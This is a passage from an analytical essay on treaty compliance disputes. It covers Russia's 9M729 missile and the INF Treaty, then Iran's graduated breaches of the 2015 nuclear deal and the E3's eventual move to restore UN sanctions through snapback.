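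Matveyevsky also said that every surface-to-surface missile launched from Kapustin Yar between 2008 and 2014 had a range below the treaty's limit, apart from strategic missiles whose launches Russia had notified to the United States. In *Moscow shows the 9M729 missile* (2019), Pavel Podvig, an independent analyst of Russian nuclear forces, noted that this directly contradicted Coats and argued that the American government should now say plainly that the general's statement was false. He noticed one possible gap in the statement. Russia must have tested the Kalibr somewhere, but the table at the briefing left out naval missiles, and the general's Russian term for "surface-to-surface" might not have included them. A Kalibr test would not explain the American charge, however, because Coats had said that the 9M729 itself made the long flights.

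The briefing could not settle the missile's range. Russia displayed a launcher and a missile container, but Topychkanov and Davis report in *Russian–United States nuclear arms control and disarmament* that it is unclear whether the container held a 9M729. The United States and most of its NATO allies stayed away. A week earlier, according to press reports, Russia had offered to display the missile and demonstrate that it could not reach a banned range, if the United States gave a similar demonstration for its missile-defence launchers in Romania. American officials replied that inspecting the missile would not establish how far it could fly, and they insisted that Russia destroy it. Their objection was reasonable, because Russia would have chosen the missile, fuel load and flight path for the demonstration. But if Russia was telling the truth, their position left it no way to prove that.

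Russia had three charges of its own:

- The United States used target missiles with ranges of around 1,000 kilometres to test its missile defences. American officials answered that the treaty allowed older rocket stages for research and that the targets had never carried warheads.
- American armed drones, Russia argued, fitted the treaty's definition of a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that flies by aerodynamic lift. American officials answered that a drone returns to base and is therefore an aircraft. The definition does not mention whether the vehicle comes back, so Russia's literal reading had some force, although nobody in 1987 was trying to ban reusable aircraft.
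- The missile-defence site in Romania used MK-41 launchers, which on ships can fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. American officials said that the land version lacked the necessary software and fire-control equipment.

Like the American charge, all three complaints concerned what counted as a banned system rather than the 500-kilometre limit itself. The complaint about the launchers gained some support on 18 August 2019, just over two weeks after the treaty ended, when the United States fired a Tomahawk more than 500 kilometres from an MK-41 on land, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Tests Ground-Launched Cruise Missile* reports. The test showed that an MK-41 could fire a Tomahawk from land, but not that the launchers in Romania could do so without modification.

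### What stayed secret

For more than three years after the 2014 finding, the American government did not name the missile in public, and outside experts guessed at several candidates. The government gave Russia more detail, including the coordinates of the tests, the companies involved, the Russian designation of the launcher's chassis and information on the missile's range (U.S. State Department, 2018). On 29 November 2017, Christopher Ford, a National Security Council official, identified the missile as the 9M729, according to CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty*. Coats said that Russia admitted the missile existed only after this, and then began disputing its range.

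The main American statements of 2018 and 2019 still gave no dates or exact distances for individual flights. They also did not explain how analysts knew that both launchers had fired the same missile, though the rest of the case depended on it. Coats gave a reason for this caution when he complained that Russia kept asking for information to learn how the United States had detected the violation. The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018) offers another explanation. Since the case rested on a pattern across many tests, the government may have had no single piece of evidence that would convince the public.

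Classified briefings persuaded the NATO allies of the American account, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Their agreement is some evidence for it, because they saw more than the public did and had good reason to want the treaty to survive. Outsiders don't have the flight data that would show which of the two official accounts is right.

### A missile just above the upper limit

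The RS-26, a Russian ballistic missile, raised a different problem at the ban's upper limit of 5,500 kilometres. In May 2012 it flew about 5,800 kilometres, after a failed attempt over the same route the previous September. In October 2012 and June 2013 it flew about 2,050 kilometres, well inside the banned range. The treaty counts a ballistic missile's range as the longest distance to which its owner has tested it, so one successful flight beyond the upper limit was apparently enough to make the RS-26 a legal intercontinental missile.

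American senators had foreseen this in 1988. Maynard Glitman, who had led the American negotiators, told them that a missile tested even once beyond 5,500 kilometres would fall outside the treaty, however many shorter flights followed. The State Department later added that if the long flight used a different configuration, such as a single light warhead, the missile could still count as a banned type when it carried a larger payload. Nobody recorded whether the Soviet Union agreed.

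The last RS-26 test carried a new payload, possibly with several warheads, so this qualification might have mattered. But the shorter flights also had an innocent explanation, because they ended at Sary-Shagan, where Russia has radars for testing whether a missile can evade defences. The United States never declared the RS-26 a violation. On Glitman's reading, a state could legally obtain a missile for targets 2,000 kilometres away by flying it far enough once.

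### Why the declaration took six years

The dates come mainly from the Congressional Research Service, which relies on press reports for some of the earlier ones.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2008 | Russia begins testing the missile |
| Late 2011 | American officials tell Congress of their concerns |
| May 2013 | They raise the matter with Russia |
| July 2014 | The United States publishes its finding of a violation |
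| December 2016 | Russia deploys the missile |
| November 2017 | The United States names the 9M729 |
| 4 December 2018 | The United States declares a "material breach" |
| 2 February 2019 | It suspends its obligations and gives six months' notice |
| 2 August 2019 | Its withdrawal takes effect |

The exception for naval and air-launched missiles caused some of the delay before 2014. Rose Gottemoeller, a senior State Department official, told a House committee in December 2015 that the United States had known about the tests since 2008 but learned only later in the series that the missile was ground-launched. Until then, as far as the United States knew, it could have been a lawful weapon for ships or aircraft. The Federation of American Scientists' *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty* suggested at the time that the early flights might have stayed under 500 kilometres. Coats's later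 account makes this unlikely, because he said the long flights came first.

Two senators suspected that the Obama administration had kept quiet to protect the New START treaty on long-range weapons while the Senate debated it. That could explain some of the silence towards Congress, but the Senate approved New START in December 2010, more than three years before the finding.

On-site inspections had ended in May 2001, and *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) uses the case to argue for planning verification over a longer period. But continued inspections might not have exposed the tests. The treaty exempted research and development launch sites from inspection, and Podvig reports that the treaty listed one such site at Kapustin Yar.

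A finding of violation also had no automatic consequence. The treaty created a Special Verification Commission to discuss compliance but gave it no power to rule on disputes. The United States did not call a meeting until October 2016, more than two years after its own finding. Its strongest lawful response was to leave the treaty, which would have freed Russia to build the missiles without limit. Russia's defence minister had told the Americans in 2004 that Russia wanted to leave, and the Americans later turned down proposals for a joint withdrawal. James Mattis, the incoming defence secretary, wrote in early 2017 that the violation would not give Russia a "significant military advantage", although it could erode arms control generally if it was allowed to stand. The United States was in much the same position as the responder in the ten-step model.

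Russia's secret tests were ordinary concealment, but its conduct after 2014 came closer to salami tactics. According to the United States, Russia finished testing the missile by 2015, put it into service at the end of 2016 and had several battalions equipped with it by late 2018. The United States objected throughout this period but stayed in the treaty.

In 2014 American officials found that the Russian missile was illegal. Their December 2018 declaration of a material breach went further, because it gave the United States grounds to suspend its own obligations. Whether a breach is material is a matter of judgement, which the 500-kilometre limit did not settle. By the time of the declaration, Russia had deployed the missile, and President Trump had announced six weeks earlier that he would leave the treaty. He cited Russia's missiles and also China's, which the treaty did not limit.

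## Iran's steps past the limits of the nuclear deal

Unlike Russia, which denied that it had broken the missile treaty, Iran announced most of its breaches of the 2015 nuclear deal beforehand. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that monitors nuclear material, measured the results to a tenth of a kilogram. Between July 2019 and May 2025, Iran's stock of enriched uranium rose from 1 percent above the deal's limit to about 40 times the limit. Governments mostly agreed on the size of the breaches but disagreed about why Iran was committing them and whether it had the right to.

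### What the deal limited

Iran concluded the deal in Vienna on 14 July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. They lifted sanctions, and Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme from 16 January 2016. The main limits appear in E3/EU+3 and Iran's *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015) and in its technical annex, E3/EU+3 and Iran's *Annex I*. (The "E3" are France, Germany and the United Kingdom.)

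- For 15 years, Iran would keep no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process, or the equivalent in other forms.
- For 15 years, it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent.
- For 10 years, it would enrich with no more than 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type, the IR-1, at its Natanz plant. It could test a few advanced centrifuges but not collect the uranium they enriched.
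- For 15 years, it would not enrich uranium at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain.
- It would export any heavy water beyond its own needs, initially put at 130 tonnes. Reactors that use heavy water can produce plutonium.

The deal's 300 kg limit is a weight of uranium hexafluoride, about a third of which is fluorine, so the limit is equivalent to 202.8 kg of uranium. Reports use both weights, often without saying which. For the same stock in August 2019, Metzler (2019), in *UN Atomic Watchdog*, gave 241.6 kg and Bloomberg's *Iran Continues Breaching Uranium Stockpile and Enrichment Limits* gave 357 kg. Comparing the first figure with 300 kg would wrongly suggest that Iran was complying. In March 2020 the energy newsletter MEES compared a stock of 1,021 kg of uranium with the 300 kg limit and described it as more than three times the limit, when it was five times the limit. The stock figures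 below are weights of uranium unless marked otherwise, so the comparable limit is 202.8 kg.

The enrichment level is the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent and weapons-grade uranium about 90 percent. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units (SWU). Turning *F* kg of feed into *P* kg of product and *W* kg of waste takes

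*P* · *V*(*x*ₚ) + *W* · *V*(*x*ᵥᵥ) − *F* · *V*(*x*_f) units,

where each *x* is the share of uranium-235 in the product, waste or feed, and *V*(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln[*x*/(1 − *x*)]. If the waste always contains 0.3 percent, making 1 kg of 90 percent uranium from natural uranium takes about 193 units. Most of that work comes early:

| Enrichment level | Uranium needed to make 1 kg at 90 percent | Share of the work already done |
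|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | 218 kg | 0% |
| 3.67% | 26.6 kg | 64% |
| 4.5% | 21.4 kg | 69% |
| 20% | 4.6 kg | 90% |
| 60% | 1.5 kg | 98% |

Uranium enriched to the permitted 3.67 percent had already undergone much of the enrichment needed to reach weapons grade, so the deal had to limit its quantity too. The permitted stock could yield less than 8 kg of weapons-grade uranium, under a third of what a bomb needs. Together, the deal's limits kept Iran's breakout time at about 12 months. Breakout time is the time Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, not including the time to build it.

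### Small excesses before 2019

The heavy-water limit was looser than the others. Iran promised to hold "no more than" 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, but the annex only "estimated" its heavy-water needs at 130 tonnes. Murphy (2016) called the 130-tonne figure a "soft limit" in *Iran once again exceeds a nuclear deal limit*.

Iran exceeded the deal's 130-tonne limit on heavy water twice in 2016. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016) describes the second occasion. Inspectors measured 130.0 tonnes on 25 October, and the agency's head raised his concerns with Iran on 2 November. On 8 November inspectors measured 130.1 tonnes. The next day, Iran told the agency by letter that it planned to send 5 tonnes abroad. The excess was less than 0.1 percent, and it brought Iran no closer to a bomb because Iran had already removed the core vessel from the heavy-water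 reactor it was building at Arak and made the vessel unusable.

In *Analysis of the IAEA’s Fourth Iran Deal Report*, the American analysts Albright and Stricker (2016) objected that Iran had kept producing heavy water for two weeks after reaching the limit, although it could have diluted the excess in a river. They thought the other parties would tolerate repeated excesses as long as Iran promised to export the surplus. Iran had also shipped about 70 tonnes to Oman before finding buyers, with the other parties' approval. In May 2017 Iran had 128.2 tonnes at home and perhaps another 11 in Oman, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Sixth Iran Nuclear Deal Report*. Counting the Oman stock would have put Iran 7 percent over the limit.

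Another dispute concerned the IR-6, an advanced centrifuge that can do several times the work of an IR-1. The annex allowed Iran to test single machines and "intermediate cascades", or linked groups, with up to 30 machines from mid-2024. Until then, a more detailed research plan that Iran had given the IAEA provided for roughly ten. Nobody had specified a tolerance for "roughly", so Iran could add a few machines and still claim to comply. The plan also allowed Iran to feed uranium into ten linked IR-6s after the first year, but it was unclear when that year began. Albright and Stricker had learned by November 2016 that Iran was doing this. It was permissible if the year began when the parties adopted the deal in October 2015, but two months early if it began when the deal took effect.

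By May 2019 Iran had installed up to 33 IR-6 centrifuges, more than even the limit of 30 that was to apply later. Associated Press' *Iran's centrifuge use questioned by UN atomic watchdog* reported a change in the IAEA's wording. The agency had previously written that Iran's research used centrifuges "within the limits defined in" the deal, but now it wrote only that Iran used centrifuges "specified in" the deal.

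The parties had also loosened the stockpile limit in private. Albright and Stricker reported that the deal's Joint Commission, a committee of all the parties, had exempted some uranium that it considered too difficult to recover. They argued that a country racing to build a bomb might try to recover it anyway.

Albright (2017) concluded in *Update on Iran's Compliance with the JCPOA Nuclear Limits* that Iran had repeatedly tested the deal's limits and in many cases exceeded them. Much of the evidence came from unnamed officials, and in November 2016 the IAEA had found both the uranium stockpile and the centrifuge research within the limits. Even on Albright's account, these excesses were small compared with what followed.

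### A step every 60 days

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran continued to comply for more than a year, according to The Iran Primer, a website of the United States Institute of Peace. In May 2019 the United States ended the sanctions waivers that had let Iran export surplus uranium and heavy water. Iran could still have stayed under the uranium limit by diluting the excess or enriching less.

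On 8 May 2019, President Hassan Rouhani announced that Iran would stop observing the stockpile limit, and would exceed the enrichment limit in 60 days unless the remaining parties delivered economic relief. Iran then took a new step about every 60 days until January 2020.

The first breach came on 1 July. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2019) put the stock at 205.0 kg, 2.2 kg (1.1 percent) over the limit. Iran would have needed more than three times as much for one bomb, and would then have had to enrich it further. It could have reversed the breach in days or weeks by diluting the surplus.

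A week later Iran raised its enrichment level to 4.5 percent. An adviser to Iran's Supreme Leader said the Bushehr power plant needed fuel at 5 percent, but the Arms Control Association's *With Further Nuclear Moves, Iran Seeks to Leverage Promised Sanctions Relief* pointed out that Russia already supplied the plant's fuel. Enriching uranium to the new level took 69 percent of the work needed to reach weapons grade, up from 64 percent at the old level. Iran could easily reverse this by blending the uranium down. The Iran Primer reported in September that the two breaches had made no significant difference to breakout time.

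The third step, in September 2019, had longer-lasting effects. Until then, Iran had tested advanced centrifuges by enriching uranium and then mixing the product back into the waste. Now it began to keep the product. It also took two groups of 164 advanced centrifuges, one of IR-2ms and one of IR-4s, out of monitored storage and started running them. Iran could dismantle the machines, but Albright and Stricker (2019) observed in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report Analysis* that it would keep the experience of running them. That experience may have been worth less than it seemed at the time. Albright and Burkhard (2022) found in *The IR-6 Centrifuge Needs Further Development* that the IR-6 was achieving only about half its theoretical output per machine.

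In November Iran began enriching uranium at Fordow with about 340 IR-1 centrifuges. These added only about 7 percent to the enrichment capacity the deal allowed, but they were inside a mountain, where they would be harder to stop with an attack. Iran could have reversed this step by shutting off the centrifuges and removing the uranium. Iran's stock of heavy water also passed 130 tonnes again that month, reaching 131.5. Albright and Stricker estimated that the advanced centrifuges and Fordow together had raised Iran's enrichment capacity by 36 percent, from about 4,550 to 6,200 SWU a year, and cut breakout time from 8–12 months to 6–10.

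The fifth step, on 5 January 2020, was mostly a declaration. Foreign Minister Javad Zarif said that Iran would no longer accept any limit on the number of its centrifuges but would keep cooperating with the IAEA. Iran made little use of this freedom in the following months. In September it was still observing the limit of 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges at Natanz and had brought its heavy water back below 130 tonnes.

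Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium grew from 372.3 kg in November 2019 to 2,442.9 kg a year later, according to the IAEA figures in The Iran Primer's *Iran's Growing Stockpiles of Enriched Uranium*. Breakout time fell to about three months. Once Iran had stopped observing the stockpile limit, it could go further past it without another announcement, and the centrifuges that the deal allowed it to run produced much of the added uranium.

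### From 4.5 to 60 percent

Assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a leading Iranian nuclear scientist, in November 2020. Within days the Iranian parliament passed a law requiring the government to enrich uranium to 20 percent, as it had before the deal. Iran began doing so at Fordow on 4 January 2021. Enriching to 20 percent takes about nine-tenths of the work needed to reach weapons grade. Iran's nuclear chief, Ali Akbar Salehi, said in April that Iran could stop immediately, and estimated that reversing all its breaches would take two or three months.

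In February 2021 Iran produced 3.6 grams of natural uranium metal, which it said would help it develop reactor fuel. The deal had banned this work because a bomb's core is made of metal. The amount was too small to use in a weapon, but Iran would keep the knowledge of how to make it.

On 23 February Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access at short notice. It also withheld footage from surveillance cameras, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Recent Irreversible Nuclear Advances*. These moves made Iran's other steps harder to reverse, though they added nothing to its stock of uranium. If inspectors do not know how many centrifuges a country has built, they cannot confirm that it has handed over all of them. Restoring access later does not fill the gap in the record unless the country also provides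 the missing footage.

On 17 April 2021 Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent. It had made about 10 kg by 30 August, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report September 2021* (2021), which put the amount needed for one nuclear explosive at roughly 40 kg. By 11 May 2024 Iran had 142.1 kg, according to the institute's *Analysis of May 2024 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2024). Iran could dilute this uranium, and soon afterwards it diluted 5.9 kg, but it had added 20.6 kg since the February report.

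Iran also expanded its centrifuge capacity. By early 2025 it was enriching with almost 16,900 machines, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of February 2025 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2025). They could do about 43,800 SWU a year, nearly ten times Iran's capacity under the deal. By the formula above, that is enough to bring 40 kg of uranium from 60 to 90 percent in about a day. The 12-month margin was gone, although in practice Iran would have needed more than a day because it would have had to rearrange its centrifuges and could not have used all of them at once.

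In August 2025 the E3 foreign ministers summarised the breaches in a letter to the United Nations (UK government, *Iran nuclear*, 2025). Citing the IAEA's report of 31 May, they put the total stock at 8,400 kg of uranium hexafluoride, "more than 40 times" the limit. That multiple is correct only if 8,400 kg is the weight of the uranium in the gas. If it is the weight of the gas itself, the stock was 28 times the limit. The table below treats 8,400 kg as the weight of the uranium and gives both weights for each stock.

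| Date of measurement or report | Uranium (kg) | Same stock as hexafluoride (kg) | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2019 | 205.0 | 303 | 1.01 |
| 19 August 2019 | 241.6 | 357 | 1.2 |
| 3 November 2019 | 372.3 | 551 | 1.8 |
| March 2020 | 1,021 | 1,510 | 5 |
| September 2020 | 2,105 | 3,110 | 10 |
| 2 November 2020 | 2,442.9 | 3,610 | 12 |
| 11 May 2024 | 6,201.3 | 9,170 | 31 |
| May 2025 | about 8,400 | about 12,400 | 41 |

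These multiples understate the later breaches because a kilogram of uranium enriched to 60 percent counts the same as a kilogram enriched to 2 percent. In May 2025 Iran had more than 400 kg at 60 percent, about 5 percent of its uranium stockpile by weight. That portion alone could yield about 35 times as much weapons-grade uranium as the entire stock the deal allowed.

### Iran's legal argument

Iran described its steps as remedies under paragraph 36 of the deal. That paragraph allowed a party to complain to the Joint Commission if it believed another party was not meeting its commitments. If the dispute procedure failed, and the complaining party considered the matter "significant non-performance", it could stop performing its own commitments "in whole or in part". Paragraph 26 also recorded Iran's statement that it would treat renewed American sanctions as grounds for doing this.

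Iran had a substantial case. The United States had restored the sanctions it had promised to lift, and the words "in part" seem to let Iran reduce its compliance gradually. Zarif repeatedly said that Iran would reverse its steps if the other parties met their obligations, as one would expect if the steps were a remedy.

The E3 ministers answered that Iran had not followed the procedure. They wrote that it had formally invoked the dispute mechanism only in July 2020, a year after its first breach, and that the participants had never recognised any earlier attempt. Paragraph 26 does not clearly let Iran skip the procedure, because it records what Iran said it would do without stating that the others accepted it. The E3 also said they had kept their own promises by leaving their sanctions lifted and setting up INSTEX, a channel for trade with Iran. Iran complained that it still could not sell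 its oil, and in July 2019 the Arms Control Association judged that INSTEX could not help with this.

Even if paragraph 36 entitled Iran to reduce its compliance, it did not limit the reduction or require it to be proportionate to the harm Iran had suffered. If Iran was free to exceed the 3.67 percent enrichment limit, the paragraph provided no basis for accepting 4.5 percent but rejecting 60 percent. It also applied only to commitments under the deal, so it could not excuse breaches of Iran's separate safeguards agreement with the IAEA.

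### Bargaining or a path to a bomb

Whether or not Iran had a legal right to stop complying, its steps in 2019 look most like bargaining. Iran announced them beforehand, left time for the Europeans to respond and began with those it could reverse most easily. When it reopened Fordow, Rouhani said that Iran would change course if it could sell its oil and bring the money home. This differs from the usual salami tactics. In Maass's model, a state does best when its rival thinks each step will be the last, but Iran told its rivals that more steps were coming in order to put pressure on them. It was attempting what Schelling called compellence, using steps small enough that the Europeans would hesitate to restore their own sanctions.

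Iran's restraint in 2020 also fits this interpretation. Arms Control Association analysts argued that Iran was avoiding anything that might stop the United States from rejoining the deal under a new president. In *Exploiting America's Declining Pressure* (2024), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank critical of the deal, instead linked Iran's escalation to the easing of American pressure around Joe Biden's election. The largest increases in enrichment did come after that election. But Iran took its first five steps during Trump's "maximum pressure" campaign, and Fakhrizadeh was killed between the election and the law on 20 percent enrichment. Weaker pressure may have made the later steps safer for Iran, but it cannot explain why Iran took the first ones.

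From 2021 there is more evidence that Iran also wanted to be able to build a bomb quickly. It gained experience with uranium metal and advanced centrifuges that it could not give back in a settlement. It also reduced monitoring, which was an awkward way to bargain because a country that wants credit for undoing its breaches needs inspectors to confirm that it has. According to the E3, Iran refused proposed agreements in March and August 2022, though a refusal could still be part of bargaining if Iran expected better terms.

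It is hard to tell from Iran's conduct whether it wanted bargaining leverage or progress toward a weapon, because its steps put pressure on other governments by bringing it closer to a bomb. Iran could trade away its uranium enriched to 60 percent or use it as a head start on a weapon, and it did not have to decide which in advance.

### Stopping at 60 percent

The deal capped enrichment at 3.67 percent and defined uranium at 20 percent or more as highly enriched. Once Iran had passed both figures, the next widely recognised level was weapons grade, at about 90 percent. Iran went to 60 percent, where the deal set no separate limit, and stayed there for four years while its stock grew.

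Stopping at 60 percent enrichment was threshold-hugging at an unwritten limit. Iran could expect other countries to see enrichment to 90 percent as a decision to build a bomb. Enriching to 60 percent left that decision open while completing 98 percent of the work needed to reach 90 percent. The gap between the two levels also matters less physically than diplomatically, because a bomb made with 60 percent uranium would be larger and heavier but could still explode.

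Keeping enrichment at one level also gave other governments fewer occasions to respond. A move from 20 to 60 percent is a distinct event, but a stock that grows by a few kilograms each month can go from a quarter of a bomb's worth to ten bombs' worth without any such event. Iran was still enriching to 60 percent when Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025. Two months later, the E3 ministers wrote that Iran's stock of more than 400 kg of uranium at that level "remains unaccounted for".

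## Declaring Iran in breach

Iran had been over the deal's limits for six years when the E3 foreign ministers wrote about the missing uranium in August 2025, but the ministers had still not made the formal complaint that would restore UN sanctions. The deal's limits were bright lines, but its trigger for sanctions was a discretionary standard. A participant had to tell the Security Council that it believed Iran's conduct amounted to "significant non-performance", and the deal did not say how large a breach counted as significant.

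Iran first exceeded a limit in July 2019, by a tiny amount. This was plainly non-performance, but each participant could decide for itself whether it was significant, without a finding from the IAEA or the agreement of the others. A government could therefore restore sanctions over a trivial breach or do nothing about an enormous one.

### From complaint to notification

The text of the deal, annexed to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* (2015), sets out the dispute procedure in paragraph 36:

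1. A participant that believes Iran is not meeting its commitments refers the issue to the Joint Commission, which has 15 days to resolve it. Iran can do the same if it has a complaint about the others.
2. If the commission fails, any participant can refer the issue to the foreign ministers, who have another 15 days. Alongside this or instead of it, the complaining or the accused party can ask a three-member Advisory Board for an opinion. Each side appoints one member, and the third is independent.
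3. The Joint Commission takes up to 5 days to consider the board's opinion, which is not binding.
4. If the complaining participant is still dissatisfied and considers the issue significant non-performance, it can stop performing some or all of its own commitments, notify the Security Council, or do both.

The procedure takes at most 35 days unless the participants agree by consensus to extend it, so the accused party cannot gain time without the complaining party's consent. Nobody can dismiss the complaint, because the issue stays unresolved until the complaining party is satisfied.

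*The dispute resolution mechanism that could lead to the snap back* (Kluwer Arbitration Blog, 2020) treats notifying the Council as a further step, after a dissatisfied participant may already stop performing its commitments. On this reading, the Europeans could have restored some of their own sanctions without involving the Council, which would have been a smaller response than UN sanctions.

### Why a veto could not keep the sanctions off

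Between 2006 and 2010 the Council passed six resolutions that demanded curbs on Iran's nuclear programme and imposed sanctions. Resolution 2231 terminated all six once Iran had carried out its first commitments under the deal.

The Council needs nine votes out of fifteen to adopt a resolution of this kind, and any of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. If restoring the sanctions had required a new resolution, Russia or China could have blocked it. The negotiators avoided this by making the Council vote on whether to keep the sanctions lifted.

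A participant's notification started a 30-day period. Any Council member could then propose a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If nobody had done so after 10 days, the Council's president had to propose one and put it to a vote before the 30 days ended. If the Council adopted no such resolution, the six old resolutions came back into force at midnight GMT after the thirtieth day.

If fourteen members wanted to keep the sanctions lifted and France did not, France could veto the resolution and the sanctions would return. A Russian veto would not help Iran, because Iran needed the resolution to pass. Russia could propose a different resolution to stop the sanctions, but that too would need nine votes, and France could veto it. Otherwise, only the complaining state could prevent the sanctions from returning, by telling the Council within the 30 days that the issue was resolved.

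Snapback had to restore all of the resolutions or none. Together they banned Iran from enriching any uranium and restricted its arms trade, finance and shipping, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025), a briefing by an organisation that follows the Council's work. The power to use snapback would expire with Resolution 2231 on 18 October 2025, ten years after the parties adopted the deal.

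### Starting the clock in January 2020

At a Joint Commission meeting on 6 December 2019, the E3 warned Iran that they might open the dispute procedure unless it reversed course. Iran instead announced its fifth step, ending all limits on its centrifuges, and the E3 opened the procedure on 14 January 2020, according to their statement published by the German Federal Foreign Office. The fifth step had changed little in practice, but the E3 were responding to all five steps. In the UK government's *Triggering the JCPoA Dispute Resolution Mechanism*, the foreign secretary told Parliament of a pattern of step-by-step non-compliance since the previous May.

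The E3 rejected Iran's claim that it was entitled to reduce its compliance and called the consequences of Iran's actions "increasingly severe and non-reversible" (JURIST, *France, Germany, UK trigger dispute mechanism under Iran nuclear deal*, 2020). They said they were not joining the American campaign of maximum pressure. Russia responded the same day that it saw no reason to trigger the dispute mechanism and that doing so might make the deal impossible to save (Iran Watch, *Comment by the Information and Press Department*, 2020).

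If the E3 had let the deadlines run, the procedure would have ended by 18 February 2020. A notification that day would have restored the sanctions around 19 March. But on 24 January Josep Borrell, the EU's foreign policy chief, announced that the participants agreed they needed more time, and Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism* records that on 4 February they extended the talks indefinitely. An extension required consensus, so Britain, France or Germany could have blocked it alone, but none did.

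### The American attempt

The United States tried to use snapback in August 2020, more than two years after it left the deal, as Davenport recounts in *Nations Rebuff U.S. on Iran* (2020). A UN arms embargo on Iran was due to end that October. On 14 August the Council rejected an American resolution to extend it, with only the Dominican Republic joining the United States in support. Six days later Secretary of State Mike Pompeo notified the Council of Iran's breaches and demanded the return of all the sanctions.

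The United States relied on the literal wording of Resolution 2231, which names it among the "JCPOA participants" (the JCPOA, or Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, is the deal's official title) and lets any participant state notify the Council. The E3, Russia and China replied that the United States had stopped being a participant when it withdrew, as President Trump had said at the time. John Bolton called the American argument "too cute by half", although he opposed the deal and had been Trump's national security adviser during the withdrawal.

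Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members wrote to oppose the move, according to Security Council Report's *Status Update since our August Forecast* (2020). The Indonesian ambassador, that month's Council president, said he could take no further action without a consensus. When the 30 days ended on 19 September, the E3 declared the American notification "incapable of having legal effect" (Iran Watch's *Joint Statement by the Foreign Ministers* (2020)).

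The E3 agreed that Iran had broken the limits, and under the resolution each participant could decide whether a breach was significant. The dispute was over whether the United States was still entitled to make that judgement. The resolution included no rule for who should settle that question, so the outcome depended on how the other members behaved. The American reading had some support in the text, but it had little effect because almost every other member treated the sanctions as still lifted.

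### Why the Europeans waited

Britain, France and Germany notified the Council on 28 August 2025, "each acting individually" as a participant in the deal, 51 days before the power to use snapback expired. They had opened the dispute procedure five years and seven months earlier, and Iran's uranium stock had since risen from less than 5 times the limit to about 40 times.

That day, the E3 gave their account of the delay, in the German Federal Foreign Office's *Joint Statement by the Foreign Ministers* (2025). They had good reason to stress their patience, because the deal required a complaining state to describe its good-faith efforts to settle the dispute. Several explanations for the delay are plausible, but each fits some years better than others.

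The small size of each step may explain why the E3 let four pass in 2019 before opening the dispute procedure, but it doesn't explain the following years well. Iran's move to 60 percent enrichment in April 2021 was large and public, and the E3 had called its conduct increasingly severe 15 months earlier. Most of the breaches they cited in August 2025 were more than four years old. The main new facts were that inspectors had lost access to the enrichment sites in June 2025 and could no longer account for the most highly enriched uranium.

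*The penalty would end the deal.* Iran had stated in the deal that it would treat a return of the UN sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments, and its officials later warned that it might also leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the basis for its remaining inspections. As in the ten-step model, the response threatened to do more harm than any single step. The Europeans did impose a penalty short of snapback. They were due to lift further sanctions under the deal in October 2023, but kept them in place because of Iran's breaches. Paragraph 36 seems to allow limited responses of this kind, but Iran's stockpile kept growing, and Iran later cited the retained sanctions as a European violation.

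*The Europeans hoped for a settlement.* From April 2021 to February 2022 they took part in negotiations to bring Iran and the United States back to the deal, which led to the two unsuccessful proposals of 2022. Restoring UN sanctions during these talks would probably have ended them. This hope explains the delay up to the autumn of 2022 better than the delay over the next three years, although the E3 said they kept trying diplomacy and the United States began new talks with Iran in 2025.

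*They partly blamed Washington.* The E3 had opposed the American withdrawal and did not want to join the pressure campaign that followed, which helps explain why they resisted snapback in 2020. But they never accepted the withdrawal as an excuse for Iran's breaches, and they blamed Iran for rejecting the 2022 proposals. If this had been their main reason, their position should have changed sooner.

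The E3 could also use snapback only once. Such a threat is worth holding back as long as the other side may settle to avoid it, provided that one can still carry it out later. Waiting preserves the bargaining advantage, although the other side may keep adding to its programme in the meantime. After 18 October 2025, the E3 could no longer have threatened snapback.

The offer that the UK government and its partners made to Iran in July 2025 is strong evidence that the deadline mattered to them. They proposed to extend Resolution 2231 and snapback for a limited period if Iran resumed negotiations, met its obligations to the IAEA and addressed their concerns about its highly enriched uranium. So they were prepared to wait again if they could keep snapback. In a letter of 8 August, they gave Iran until the end of the month.

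The E3 also had a procedural reason for choosing August. According to Security Council Report, they wanted the 30 days to finish before Russia took over the Council presidency in October. The Council's president might have to put the resolution to a vote, and the American attempt in 2020 had shown that a president could decline to act.

### The case against the notification

Iran, Russia and China argued that the E3 had no right to use snapback. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote in a letter of 20 July 2025 that the E3 had lost their status as participants through "flagrant violations" of their own commitments. Iran complained that they had failed to deliver the promised economic benefits, had kept some national sanctions and had sided with the United States. At the start of September, the Iranian, Russian and Chinese foreign ministers signed a joint letter that called the European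 move "legally and procedurally flawed" (The New Arab, *China, Russia join Iran in rejecting E3 sanctions on Tehran*, 2025).

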